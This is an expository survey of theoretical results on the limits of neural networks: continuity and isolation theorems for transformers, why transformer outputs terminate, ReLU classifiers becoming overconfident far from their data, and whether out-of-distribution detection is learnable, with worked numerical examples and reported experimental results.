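A text can be arbitrarily far in edit distance from the training texts only if it is arbitrarily long, so claims about the limit of increasing distance are claims about ever longer inputs. Researchers call a model's ability to perform a task on inputs longer than those it was trained on length generalisation. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) cites a 2024 conjecture by Zhou and colleagues about transformers, the design behind most current language models. They proposed that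 a transformer can achieve length generalisation on an algorithmic task if a simple enough program for the task exists in RASP, a restricted programming language.

The 2026 paper combines several models, each handling one part of a task. If every component works on inputs of a given length, and the theorem's other conditions also hold at that length, the combined model works at that length too. The theorem doesn't show that the components work on longer inputs, and the paper states that its theory doesn't prove length generalisation for arbitrary pretrained or fine-tuned transformers.

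In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on what any single transformer of a common kind can do at all text lengths. Their theorem uses relative Hamming distance to measure how far apart texts are, so it concerns long texts that are close together.

In these transformers, each attention layer computes a weighted average at every position. At the last position n, the average is

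$$a_n = \frac{w_{1n}v_1 + w_{2n}v_2 + \dots + w_{nn}v_n}{w_{1n} + w_{2n} + \dots + w_{nn}}$$

where vᵢ is a vector computed from position i, and the positive weight wᵢₙ determines how much position i contributes. The layer then combines this average with the vector already at position n. Each position uses only itself and earlier positions. The transformer also needs information about where each token stands, which positional encodings provide. Pasten and colleagues assume that these encodings are compact, meaning that all their vectors lie in one closed and bounded set, however long the text. Two standard methods, sinusoidal and rotary encodings, satisfy this assumption.

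Their continuity theorem concerns the probabilities T(α) that such a transformer gives to each possible next token after a text α. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for any two texts α and β of the same length and with the same last token,

$$d_H(\alpha,\beta) \le \delta \quad\text{implies}\quad \|T(\alpha) - T(\beta)\| \le \varepsilon$$

where d_H is relative Hamming distance. The same δ works for every length. If δ were 0.001, changing up to 1,000 tokens of a million-token text could move no next-token probability by more than ε.

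The inputs to a single layer all lie in a compact set, so each token's weight lies between two positive constants c and C. If a share δ of the n tokens changes, the changed tokens weigh at most δnC in total, while all n tokens weigh at least nc. The changed tokens' share of the average is therefore at most δC/c, which becomes negligible as δ shrinks. The last token must stay the same because the layer also uses it directly.

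The proof is harder for a model with several layers, because a changed token can affect every later position. Early positions average over few tokens, so changing the first token can alter them considerably. But at most a fraction δn/j of the first j tokens are changed, which is small unless j is a small fraction of n. Pasten and colleagues use this to show that after each layer, most of the vectors, including the last, stay close to their original values. The same argument then applies to the next layer.

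### Two patterns that one transformer cannot learn

Continuity limits which patterns a transformer can learn together. Pasten and colleagues say a transformer "eventually learns" an infinite sequence if, from some length onwards, it always gives the correct next token the highest probability, by at least some fixed positive margin.

One such sequence is all zeros. Another has 1s separated by growing blocks of zeros (1 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 ...), with the k-th 1 at position k(k + 1)/2. Its first 5,050 positions contain 100 1s, or about 2%, and its first 500,500 contain 1,000, or about 0.2%. The relative Hamming distance between the two sequences therefore tends to zero, although they differ in infinitely many positions.

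Suppose a transformer has learned the all-zero sequence and, after enough zeros, gives another zero a probability at least ε higher than any other token. By continuity, there is a δ such that changing at most a share δ of the tokens, but not the last, moves each probability by at most ε/3. In a long enough beginning of the spaced sequence, at most a share δ of the tokens are ones. If that beginning ends in a zero, the transformer therefore still gives zero the highest probability, by at least ε/3. This includes beginnings that stop at the end of a block of zeros, where the next token is a one. The transformer makes this mistake infinitely often, so it hasn't learned the spaced sequence.

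The isolation theorem generalises the argument. For every sequence a transformer eventually learns, there is a distance δ within which it can't eventually learn any other sequence, unless the two differ in only finitely many positions. For example, a single transformer of this kind can eventually learn at most one of these four sequences: all zeros, or zeros except for ones at the powers of 2, at the squares, or at the primes.

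The theorem also implies that no transformer can learn all periodic sequences. A sequence with a one at every k-th position is at distance 1/k from the all-zero sequence, so a transformer that has learned the all-zero sequence must fail to learn the sequence with ones for all large enough k. But for any finite set of periodic sequences, some transformer can learn them all.

The theorems depend on the required margin, because a transformer may still rank the correct token first every time if the margin can shrink towards zero as the text grows. They also don't cover unbounded positional encodings or attention scores that grow with the logarithm of the text's length. If a model first writes out intermediate steps, the theorems apply only if the number of steps doesn't grow with the input.

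### Do these limits appear in practice?

Pasten and colleagues tested language models on a text of 190 zeros, preceded by an instruction to complete the sequence with zeros and ones. For each number of flips they tested, they made 100 copies of the text and flipped randomly chosen zeros in each, but never the last one. With one flipped zero, about 1% of the sequence, no model's next token changed on any copy. With nine flipped zeros, about 5%, only two models' next tokens changed on any copy. Flips near the end had the most effect, and flips near the beginning had almost none. The models became more sensitive when Pasten and colleagues scaled the attention scores with the logarithm of the length, a modification that their theorems don't cover.

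This experiment is only weak evidence of a limitation, because zero is a sensible prediction after 181 zeros and nine randomly placed ones. A model that responded perfectly to every flip could still predict zero.

In a second experiment, changing one token changed the correct answer. Pasten and colleagues made two versions of each of 100 Python functions, one correct and one with a single-token syntax error, such as "for" in place of an equals sign. After two worked examples, the model had to answer 1 if the code had no syntax errors and 0 otherwise. Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer in 21% of the pairs, and phi-4 in none. Larger gemma-3 models were more sensitive to the error than smaller ones. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini did much better but still had error rates of at least 20%.

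These failures are compatible with continuity, but a model can also miss a syntax error because it has learned the task poorly. Larger models did better, so the 2025 results don't set a fixed limit for later models. This is consistent with the theorem, since δ depends on the model.

To test isolation, Pasten and colleagues gave models a repeating pattern of 0s followed by a single 1 and had them continue it for 505 tokens. Llama-2-7b succeeded with short periods and failed beyond a critical period, which was longer when the prompt contained more repetitions. Most of the other models also had a critical period, but gemma-2b and gemma-2-2b showed none in the range tested. The theorem doesn't predict failure at any particular period, so neither outcome contradicts it.

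The main gap in the continuity theorem at practical lengths is that it proves δ exists without giving its value. Two different texts of n tokens are at least 1/n apart, so if δ is below 1/L, where L is the context length, the theorem doesn't apply to any two different texts of the same length that fit in the context. Any rule for predicting the next token satisfies the theorem's conclusion on texts of up to L tokens, since we can choose δ below 1/L. The theorem restricts transformers only because the same δ has to work for all lengths.

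In the proof, the changed tokens' share of the average is at most δC/c, which gives some idea of how small δ might be. Attention weights are usually exponentials of scores, so if the scores range from −10 to 10, C/c is e²⁰, or about 4.9 × 10⁸. To guarantee a share below 1%, only about one token in 49 billion could then be changed. This is a worst-case bound. A real model may be insensitive to much larger changes, as the experiments with zeros suggest, but evidence of that has to come from measurements of the model.

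### Why a transformer's output ends

Some claims about texts of any length can also be proved. A language model's output ends when the model generates a special end-of-sequence symbol, and otherwise goes on forever. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers ends its output with probability one.

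A model's output may never end, even if the end symbol has a positive probability at every step. Du and colleagues construct a recurrent network, an older design that updates one internal state token by token, in which the end symbol has probability 1/(eᵗ + 1) at step t, starting from t = 0. This probability falls so quickly that the output ends with a probability of only about 0.702. In another of their examples, the end symbol has probability 1/(t + 1), which also tends to zero, but slowly enough that the output ends with probability one.

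For transformers, compactness prevents the probability from approaching zero. At each position, the first layer receives the sum of one of finitely many token embeddings and a position vector with coordinates between −1 and 1. These sums all lie in one compact set, whatever the length of the text. Attention replaces vectors with weighted averages, which can't be longer than the longest vector being averaged. The other operations in a layer are continuous and act on each position separately, and a continuous function maps a compact set to a compact set. Since the number of layers is fixed, the last layer's output vectors also lie in one compact set for texts of every length.

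The probability of the end symbol is a continuous, positive function on that set, so it has a minimum ε > 0. The chance that the output continues past t tokens is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

which tends to zero as t grows. The proof works even though the input space is unbounded under edit distance. As a text grows, it can get arbitrarily far from the training texts, but the transformer's internal vectors can't get arbitrarily far from those it computes for the training texts. In the recurrent network that may never stop, by contrast, the internal state simply equals t and grows without limit.

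Du and colleagues' guarantee applies to sampling from the model's full distribution. A method that discards unlikely tokens, such as nucleus sampling, may discard the end symbol every time. The minimum ε can also be extremely small. If the 50,001 logits (one for each token and one for the end symbol) can take any values between −20 and 20, ε may be as low as 8.5 × 10⁻²³. The proof then guarantees only that the average output has at most about 10²² tokens.

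## Do networks become overconfident far from their data, and does the proof hold for images?

A transformer's inner vectors stay in a compact set however long the text is, but a ReLU network's logits can grow without limit if its input can be any list of real numbers. Hein and colleagues used this to prove that the network's confidence in some class tends to 1 as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. The proof relies on inputs that no image file can contain, so it doesn't settle whether networks are overconfident on images.

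### Why a ReLU network is piecewise affine

An affine function, such as 3x + 2, multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds a constant. Each hidden layer of a ReLU network applies affine functions and then replaces negative results with zero. For a given input, each hidden unit is either on and passes its value through, or off and outputs zero. Across inputs that share the same on-off pattern, the whole network is a chain of affine functions, which is itself affine.

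A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions, and the network is affine on each of them. These regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside the region. In the first layer, the inputs that switch a given unit on lie on one side of a flat boundary, so they form a half-space. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the same is true of each unit in the second layer, and so on. Every region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex.

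Networks with convolutional or residual layers, average or max pooling, or leaky ReLU units (which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero) are also piecewise affine. The theorem therefore covers most image classifiers of its time.

### Why scaling an input drives confidence to 1

Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor t. The points tx form a ray that starts at the origin. Since the regions are convex, the ray can't leave a region and come back to it, so it crosses each region in a single stretch. Finitely many stretches cover an infinitely long ray, so one of them must be infinite. From some factor onwards, the ray therefore stays in one region, where the logits are

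$$f_k(tx) = t\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

Here v_k and a_k are the weights and the constant for class k in that region, and the angle brackets denote the inner product.

Let k\* be the class with the largest inner product ⟨v_k, x⟩. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in the same region. Two classes can then tie only if x lies on one of finitely many hyperplanes, which have zero volume. This is why the theorem says "almost any" input. For every other x,

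$$p_{k^*}(tx) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\ne k^*} e^{-t\langle v_{k^*}-v_k,\,x\rangle + a_k - a_{k^*}}}$$

All the inner products in the exponents are positive, so each exponential tends to zero as t grows, and the confidence tends to 1.

The formula also shows how large t has to be. Write g for the smallest of these inner products and b for the largest difference a_k − a_k\*. Once the ray is in its final region, the confidence is at least 1 − ε whenever

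$$t \ge \frac{1}{g}\left(b + \log\frac{(K-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

For ten classes and a confidence of 99.9%, the logarithm is about 9.1. But g depends on the network and on the direction of x, and the theorem doesn't establish how small it can be.

The assumption about identical weights can fail. If every unit of some layer is off throughout the final region, the network's output and confidence are constant there. Hein and colleagues consider this very unlikely in a normally trained network, and it would affect only the rays that end up in such a region.

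Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant T. This divides both g and b by T, so reaching a given confidence requires a larger factor, but confidence still approaches 1 as the factor grows.

### A network with two classes on the line

Let the training set be S = {0.2, 0.5, 0.9}, with the first two points in class A and the third in class B. Suppose that training produced the logits

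$$f_A(x) = 5\max(0,\,0.8-x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_B(x) = 5\max(0,\,x-0.6)$$

This network has three regions. Only A's unit is active below 0.6, both units are active between 0.6 and 0.8, and only B's unit is active above 0.8. The network labels all three training points correctly, with confidences of 95%, 82% and 82%.

Above 0.8, B's logit exceeds A's by 5x − 3, so the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{3-5x}}$$

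This is 88% at x = 1 and 99.9% at x = 2. At x = 5, it differs from 1 by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Scaling up any input except 0, which scaling leaves unchanged, leads to near-certainty in B if the input is positive and in A if it is negative.

If the input space is [0, 1], the network's highest confidence is 98.2%, at x = 0. A confidence of 99.9% requires an input below −0.58 or above 1.98. Multiplying both logits by ten gives a network that is more than 99.9% confident on 86% of the interval. The theorem applies equally to both networks, although only the second reaches 99.9% confidence on inputs in [0, 1].

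Distance from S is also a poor predictor of confidence within the interval. The inputs 0 and 0.7 are both 0.2 from S, and no input is farther, but the original network is 98.2% confident at 0 and exactly undecided at 0.7.

### Where the proof leaves the box

The proof requires the scaling factor t to grow without limit, but a ray leaves the box [0, 1]ᵈ as soon as its largest coordinate exceeds 1. In an image of uniform noise with 3,072 values, the largest is about 0.9997 on average, so the image can be scaled up by a factor of only about 1.0003. Hein and colleagues also write that arbitrarily high confidence requires an unbounded domain, and that the theorem does not directly apply to images because they lie in [0, 1]ᵈ.

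The theorem's conclusion is false for the box. A network's confidence is continuous and never equals 1, and the box is compact, so the confidence has a maximum below 1. But this maximum may be extremely close to 1. With two classes and a largest logit difference of 20, it is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The proof uses multiplication but no metric. Under the capped metric min(d, 1), every point on the ray is within 1 of the training set S, yet the confidence still tends to 1. The theorem is about points "far away" only under a metric, such as Euclidean distance, for which the distance from S grows without limit along the ray.

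### What happened when the scaled images went back into the box

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem on networks for four image datasets, using LeNet for MNIST and ResNets for the rest. They drew uniform noise images and searched for the smallest factor t ≥ 1 by which they could multiply each image to make the network 99.9% confident. They also projected scaled images back into the box, which replaces every value above 1 with 1, and counted how many still had confidence above 95%. The table gives the median factor over 10,000 trials and the share of confident predictions after projection. ACET is the training method they proposed to reduce overconfidence.

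| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Above 95% after projection, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Above 95% after projection, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

The proof does not apply to inputs confined to the box [0, 1]ᵈ, but networks can still be overconfident there. Ordinary networks were highly confident about nearly all of the projected images, which lie in the box and resemble nothing in the training data.

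The projected images are an unusual sample, though. At a factor of 28.1, about 96% of the values in a noise image exceed 1, so projection makes it nearly white with a few darker specks. At a factor of 1.5, only a third do. The experiment therefore shows overconfidence on some kinds of bright noise, but we can't conclude that the overconfidence extends to 98% of the box.

Hein and colleagues got less extreme results with a second kind of noise, which they made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing uniform noise, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. The ordinary networks' mean confidence on these images was 46% for MNIST, 72% for SVHN, 83% for CIFAR-10 and 61% for CIFAR-100. It rose to 100% for all four when an adversary could change every value by up to 0.3 to raise the confidence. The box contains many inputs that look like noise and receive nearly 100% confidence,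 and a gradient search finds them easily.

### Training a network to be unsure about noise

ACET stands for adversarial confidence enhanced training. Half of each training batch consists of labelled images and half of noise. For each noise image Z, the method searches for the image within 0.3 of Z, in the maximum norm, on which the network is most confident. It then adjusts the network to be less confident there. The training objective is

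$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty\le 0.3}\;\max_k\,\log p_k(u)\right]$$

The first term rewards correct labels on the training images, and the second penalises confidence near noise. A simpler version, CEDA, skips the search and penalises confidence on the noise images themselves.

The table gives the mean confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs, of which the test used only classrooms.

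| Test images | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| LSUN classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered by an adversary | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

With ten classes, confidence can't drop below 10%, so ACET did almost as well as possible on both kinds of noise. With ACET, the test error on CIFAR-10 also fell from 8.87% to 8.44%. CEDA's failure on altered noise shows that a network can have low confidence at a point but high confidence nearby.

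Training a network to be unsure about noise had an uneven effect on its confidence on real photographs. Confidence dropped sharply on house numbers but barely changed on CIFAR-100 images and classrooms. Hein and colleagues attribute this to the similar structure of the images. The training therefore doesn't reliably make a network unsure about photographs of unfamiliar objects.

ACET can't change the limit either, since the network is still piecewise affine. Scaled noise still reached 99.9% confidence, at larger factors for three datasets and at the same factor for CIFAR-100. The 0.0% for MNIST after projection may mean less than it seems to, because at a factor of 3.0 × 10¹⁵ almost every value exceeds 1, so projection turns all the noise images into the same white square.

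The method can't work by covering the box with examples either. Over 100 passes through CIFAR-10, training uses about five million noise images, and by the volume argument, the neighbourhoods it searches around them make up less than 10⁻⁶⁷⁰ of the box. The network's low confidence on new noise images must therefore come from how it generalises, and nothing in the method guarantees that confidence will be low.

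### A guarantee for radial basis functions that images may not reach

Radial basis function networks instead become less confident far from the training points, because their bumps fade with distance. All logits approach zero, so the K classes become equally likely. Hein and colleagues prove that every class probability is within ε of 1/K once d(x, S)² is at least (1/γ) log(α/log(1 + Kε)), where γ sets how narrow the bumps are and α bounds how much the bump weights of two classes differ.

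The proof compares the logits of two classes, r and k. Every bump is at most exp(−γd(x, S)²) high at x, because no training point is nearer than d(x, S). Therefore

$$|f_r(x)-f_k(x)| \le \alpha\,e^{-\gamma d(x,S)^2} \le \log(1+K\varepsilon)$$

where the second inequality is the distance condition rearranged. Each class probability is then at most (1 + Kε)/K, which equals 1/K + ε. It is at least 1/(K(1 + Kε)), which is no less than 1/K − ε.

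Unlike the ReLU theorem, this is a bound at a finite distance, and it applies to any input that is far enough from S. But a box may have no such input. Take images with d = 3,072 values, K = 10 classes, ε = 0.01 and α = 100. The condition becomes

$$d(x,S)^2 \ge \frac{6.96}{\gamma}$$

The squared distance between any two images in the box is at most 3,072, so if γ is below about 0.0023, no image meets the condition, whatever the training set.

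With 50,000 training images, the corner argument guarantees an image at a squared distance of about 763, so some image meets the condition if γ is at least about 0.0091. For γ between 0.0023 and 0.0091, whether any image meets the condition depends on the training set. If γ is at least about 0.041, the required distance is at most 13, and almost all uniform noise meets the condition.

However, narrow bumps can also lower the network's confidence on ordinary test images. One CIFAR-10 test image is at least 13.7 from the training set, so with γ = 0.041 the theorem guarantees low confidence on that image too. The guarantee depends only on distance, and some ordinary test images are farther from the training set than some unrelated images.

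Hein and colleagues called it an important open problem to find a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee. Several repairs followed. Some control only the limit at infinity, and others give bounds that can apply within the box.

### Averaging over uncertain weights

A Bayesian network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution and averages the predictions. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed the case of two classes and Gaussian weights. Let f(x) be the difference between the two logits at the average weights, and v(x) the variance of this difference. With a standard approximation, the confidence is σ(|z(x)|), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and

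$$z(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}v(x)}}$$

Far along a ray, f grows in proportion to t and v in proportion to t². The numerator and the denominator therefore grow at the same rate, and their ratio levels off. If only the last layer has uncertain weights, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\sigma(|z(tx)|) \le \sigma\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

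where λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance of the weights in the direction where they are most certain.

This guarantee concerns the limit at infinity, where it keeps the confidence below 1 but doesn't bring it down to 1/2. For networks without constant terms, the confidence also stays below its limit once the input is scaled by a large enough finite factor, but the theorem doesn't say how large.

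The guarantee can be weak for the network on the line. For large x, B's last-layer weight is 5. If that weight's variance is 1, the confidence tends to 99.97% as x grows. Raising the variance to 25 lowers this limit to 83%, but it also lowers the confidence at the training point 0.9 from 82% to 75%. Kristiadi and colleagues describe the same trade-off and choose the variance by testing the network on both familiar images and noise.

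The paper's experiments used the Laplace approximation, which estimates the uncertainty of the weights from the curvature of the training objective and needs no retraining. Networks with two classes were tested on uniform noise scaled by a factor of 100. The ordinary networks had mean confidences between 98.8% and 100%, while the versions with an uncertain last layer had 50.6% to 67.5%. For networks with more classes, which the theorem doesn't cover, the factor was 2,000. Making the last layer uncertain lowered mean confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10, but only from 100.0% to 99.9% for MNIST. The MNIST result contradicts the paper's conclusion that all the Bayesian methods perform well far from the data. Making every layer uncertain reduced the MNIST figure to 55.6% with the best of the methods tested.

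Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the scaled inputs are not images. The experiment tests the theory for unbounded inputs, so it can't show how the network would treat unfamiliar images, whose pixel values are bounded.

### Adding uncertainty that grows faster

The Bayesian limit stays above 1/2 because the variance grows only as fast as t². Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, add to each logit a random function whose variance grows like t³. The denominator of z then grows like t^(3/2) while the numerator still grows like t, so z tends to zero. Using the same kind of approximations as before, they prove that for any number of classes K, the probability of each class tends to exactly 1/K.

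The added function comes from infinitely many ReLU units, placed at regular intervals along each coordinate and pointing away from the origin. Its mean is zero, so it leaves the average logits unchanged. Its variance at an input x with n coordinates is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{3n}\sum_{i=1}^n |x_i|^3$$

where σ² is now a constant that the designer chooses. This variance is zero at the origin and increases slowly near it, which is why the method hardly affects predictions around the data.

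But no coordinate exceeds 1 within the box, so the added variance is at most σ²/3, regardless of the number of pixels. With σ² = 1, this shrinks the logits by at most 6%. The theorem only describes the limit, and confidence can approach it slowly. Adding this variance to the network on the line lowers its confidence at x = 1 only from 88% to 87%. As x increases, confidence rises above 99% near x = 3, then falls to 80% at x = 100 and 53% at x = 10,000.

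To affect actual images, the extension adds the same kind of random function to the network's inner layers and tunes σ² for each layer. With σ² tuned on noise images, a CIFAR-10 network accepted 24.2% of unfamiliar images, down from 29.8%. Both figures are averages over five datasets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. The limit theorem doesn't guarantee this experimental improvement.

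### Bounds at a finite distance and around single images

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, combine a classifier with two density models, one for the training images and one for a broad collection of other images. Write p_in(x) and p_out(x) for the two densities and q_k(x) for the classifier's own probabilities. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally likely beforehand, the combined prediction is

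$$p_k(x) = \frac{q_k(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+\frac1K\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and those in p_out are wider. Far from the data, p_in therefore falls to zero faster than p_out, and every class probability tends to 1/K.

The theorem also gives an explicit distance from the training set beyond which no class probability exceeds (1 + ε)/K. A simple case shows where this distance comes from. Suppose that each density is a single bump in d dimensions, both with the same centre, and that their widths are σ and θ, with θ larger. At distance r from the centre, the bound holds if

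$$r^2 \ge \frac{2\left(d\log\frac{\theta}{\sigma}+\log\frac{K-1}{\varepsilon}\right)}{\frac{1}{\sigma^2}-\frac{1}{\theta^2}}$$

For the three training points on the line, a single bump is centred at 0.53 with a width σ of about 0.29. With θ = 2σ, K = 2 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee starts 0.82 from the centre, so it covers no input in [0, 1]. With d = 3,072 dimensions, ten classes and the same ε and ratio of widths, it starts about 1.36σ√d from the centre. A typical draw from the narrower bump is about σ√d from the centre, so the guarantee starts only about 36% farther out than a typical draw.

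Whether images reach this distance depends on the metric. Meinke and Hein modify Euclidean distance by stretching the directions in which the training images vary little, up to 1,000 times as much as the direction in which they vary most. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so noise differs from photographs mainly in the stretched directions. The box is still bounded under this metric, but noise is much farther from the training images relative to their spread.

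A second result bounds the confidence over a ball around any chosen input. For each of 200 uniform noise images, Meinke and Hein computed the largest ball on which their CIFAR-10 network's confidence was guaranteed to stay below 11%. They then searched the same balls for inputs that would fool nine other methods. For eight of them, in at least 90.5% of the balls, the search found an input that the method scored as more like the training data than the median test image. For the ninth, ACET, it found no such input. Most of the nine methods had separated unaltered noise from CIFAR-10 well, so tests on the noise images alone had missed the problem.

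The density models are too simple to give useful guarantees for inputs that resemble the training images. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, replace them with a small second network that estimates the probability s(x) that an input is familiar. The combined prediction is s(x)q_k(x) + (1 − s(x))/K. Since q_k(x) can't exceed 1, the confidence is at most

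$$\frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\,s(x)$$

To bound s over a neighbourhood, the method starts with an interval of possible values for each pixel and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each unit's output. If s is at most 0.3 for every image within 0.01 of x, a ten-class network can be at most 37% confident on any of them.

This bound works inside the box because it doesn't depend on distance from the training set. One has to compute it for each image, and it may be too high to be useful. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, a CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 98.3%, which was guaranteed to stay at or above 53.3% even if an adversary changed each value in every house number by up to 0.01. For smooth noise, the guaranteed AUROC was 38.2%, which is worse than guessing. Attacks reduced an ordinary network's AUROC to below 1% in both cases. Adding the guarantee barely changed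 accuracy, which was 94.99% with it and 95.01% without it.

Meinke and colleagues also retrained ACET, using photographs instead of noise as the unfamiliar images. Its AUROC against house numbers fell from 99.3% to 4.6% under the same attack. ACET had resisted attacks that started from noise, but not attacks that started from real photographs.

A separate theorem in the same work covers the limit at infinity. The second network's last hidden layer has nonnegative outputs, and its final weights are all negative. If any of that layer's outputs grows along a ray, s(x) tends to zero and every class probability tends to 1/K.

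### An extra class, and networks with bounded logits

The extra-class method of *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* gives the added class a logit that depends on the squares of the features in the last hidden layer. Writing G_j(x) for these features, it is

$$f_{K+1}(x) = \sum_j w_j\,G_j(x)^2 + b \qquad\text{with all } w_j > 0$$

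The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, so the squares eventually overtake them. For a ReLU network and almost any input, the probability of the extra class tends to 1 along the ray. This result is also a limit, and it doesn't specify how far along the ray the input must be. In the network on the line, with w = 0.1 and b = 0, the extra class overtakes B only at x = 50.6. Within the box, the extra class's behavior depends on training, which uses a separate set of unfamiliar images.

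The same paper points out that some networks don't have the problem at infinity. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's outputs to a fixed mean and spread for each input, so the logits computed from them stay bounded however large the input is. Batch normalisation instead applies constants learned during training, so a large enough input still produces large logits.

Transformers, including many that classify images, usually contain layer normalisation, so the ReLU theorem may not apply to them even when inputs are unbounded. They may still be overconfident. If ten logits can each lie anywhere between −10 and 10, the confidence can be as high as 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁸.

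The confidence levels on noise and scaled images were measured in LeNet and ResNet models from 2018 to 2021, so they are weak evidence about the image models of 2025 and 2026. Unrelated photographs still cause some confusion, since even the best method in *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) does not fully separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

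## Does a bounded input space make unfamiliar inputs detectable in theory?

A classifier's confidence can be a poor guide to whether an input is familiar, even inside the box of valid images. Learning theorists have therefore asked whether a learner can find a better rule from the training data alone. A bounded input space doesn't guarantee that it can. It helps if a known distance also separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but a guarantee may still require far more training examples than anyone could collect.

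### What the learner sees

Garov and Chaudhuri set up the problem as follows. The learner draws samples from the training distribution and never sees the OOD distribution. It outputs a rule that accepts or rejects every possible input. At test time, each input comes from the OOD distribution with probability α and from the training distribution otherwise. The risk of a rule is its probability of error:

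$$\text{risk} = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{reject}) + \alpha\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{accept})$$

Rejecting every input gives a risk of 1 − α, and accepting every input gives a risk of α.

*GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any training distribution, some OOD distribution makes the detector no better than random guessing. One such distribution is the training distribution itself. Theorists therefore choose a collection of pairs, each a training distribution and an OOD distribution, and ask whether a single learner can do well on every pair.

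Detection is *uniformly learnable* for a collection if the number of samples needed is known in advance. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there must be a number N such that, for every pair in the collection, N samples yield a rule within ε of the lowest possible risk with probability at least 1 − δ. Under *non-uniform* learnability, the learner must reach the same accuracy, but its stopping time can depend on the samples it has seen. It must stop with probability one, but no single N has to work for all pairs.

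Overlapping distributions are a problem under either definition. Suppose the training data is uniform on [0, 1] and the OOD data is uniform on [0.4, 0.6]. Rejecting the inner interval adds 0.2(1 − α) to the risk and accepting it adds α, so rejecting is better only if α exceeds 1/6, which a learner can't determine without knowing α. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that such overlaps make detection unlearnable when α can take any value, provided the available rules can get arbitrarily close to zero error on familiar inputs and, separately, on unfamiliar ones. Most positive results therefore assume the two supports are disjoint. Some rule then has zero risk, and Garov and Chaudhuri show that knowing α no longer affects what is learnable.

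### Finite and compact input spaces

Fang and colleagues use a uniform definition of learnability, and their rules must also assign accepted inputs to the right class. The learner picks its rule from a fixed set, such as all the functions that a network of a given size can compute. They prove that detection is not learnable for the collection of all pairs with disjoint supports if this set meets three conditions:

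- Its VC dimension is finite. This is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every pattern of accepting and rejecting.
- For every input, some rule in the set rejects it.
- There is no limit on how many inputs a rule in the set can accept.

Neural networks of a fixed size usually meet the first two conditions, and a finite input space rules out the third. As a result, for fully connected ReLU networks, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer, some network size makes detection learnable for all pairs with disjoint supports if and only if the input space is finite. The theorem also assumes that mistaking one known class for another never incurs a higher loss than rejecting a familiar input. Fang and colleagues call the raw input space the "feature space". The same criterion holds for detectors that apply a threshold to softmax confidence, and the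 extended version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves a counterpart for AUROC.

The box [0, 1]ᵈ is bounded but infinite, so it fails the criterion. The set of images that a file can store is finite and meets it, but the network required would be far too large to build. Fang and colleagues prove that, with a single known class, the set of rules must include every possible rule except perhaps the one that rejects everything. There are 2ᴺ rules for N possible inputs, so the network needs at least N bits of weights. For images of CIFAR-10's size, N is about 10⁷³⁹⁸.

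*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* remarks that its result for finite input spaces extends to compact ones if the supports of the in-distribution and OOD data are more than τ apart. Far-OOD detection is then uniformly learnable on the closed box, provided three other conditions hold. The set of accept-or-reject rules must still be almost complete, the loss function must still satisfy the earlier assumption, and the classifier for the known classes must be agnostically PAC learnable, which means that enough samples from any distribution bring it close to the best classifier available.

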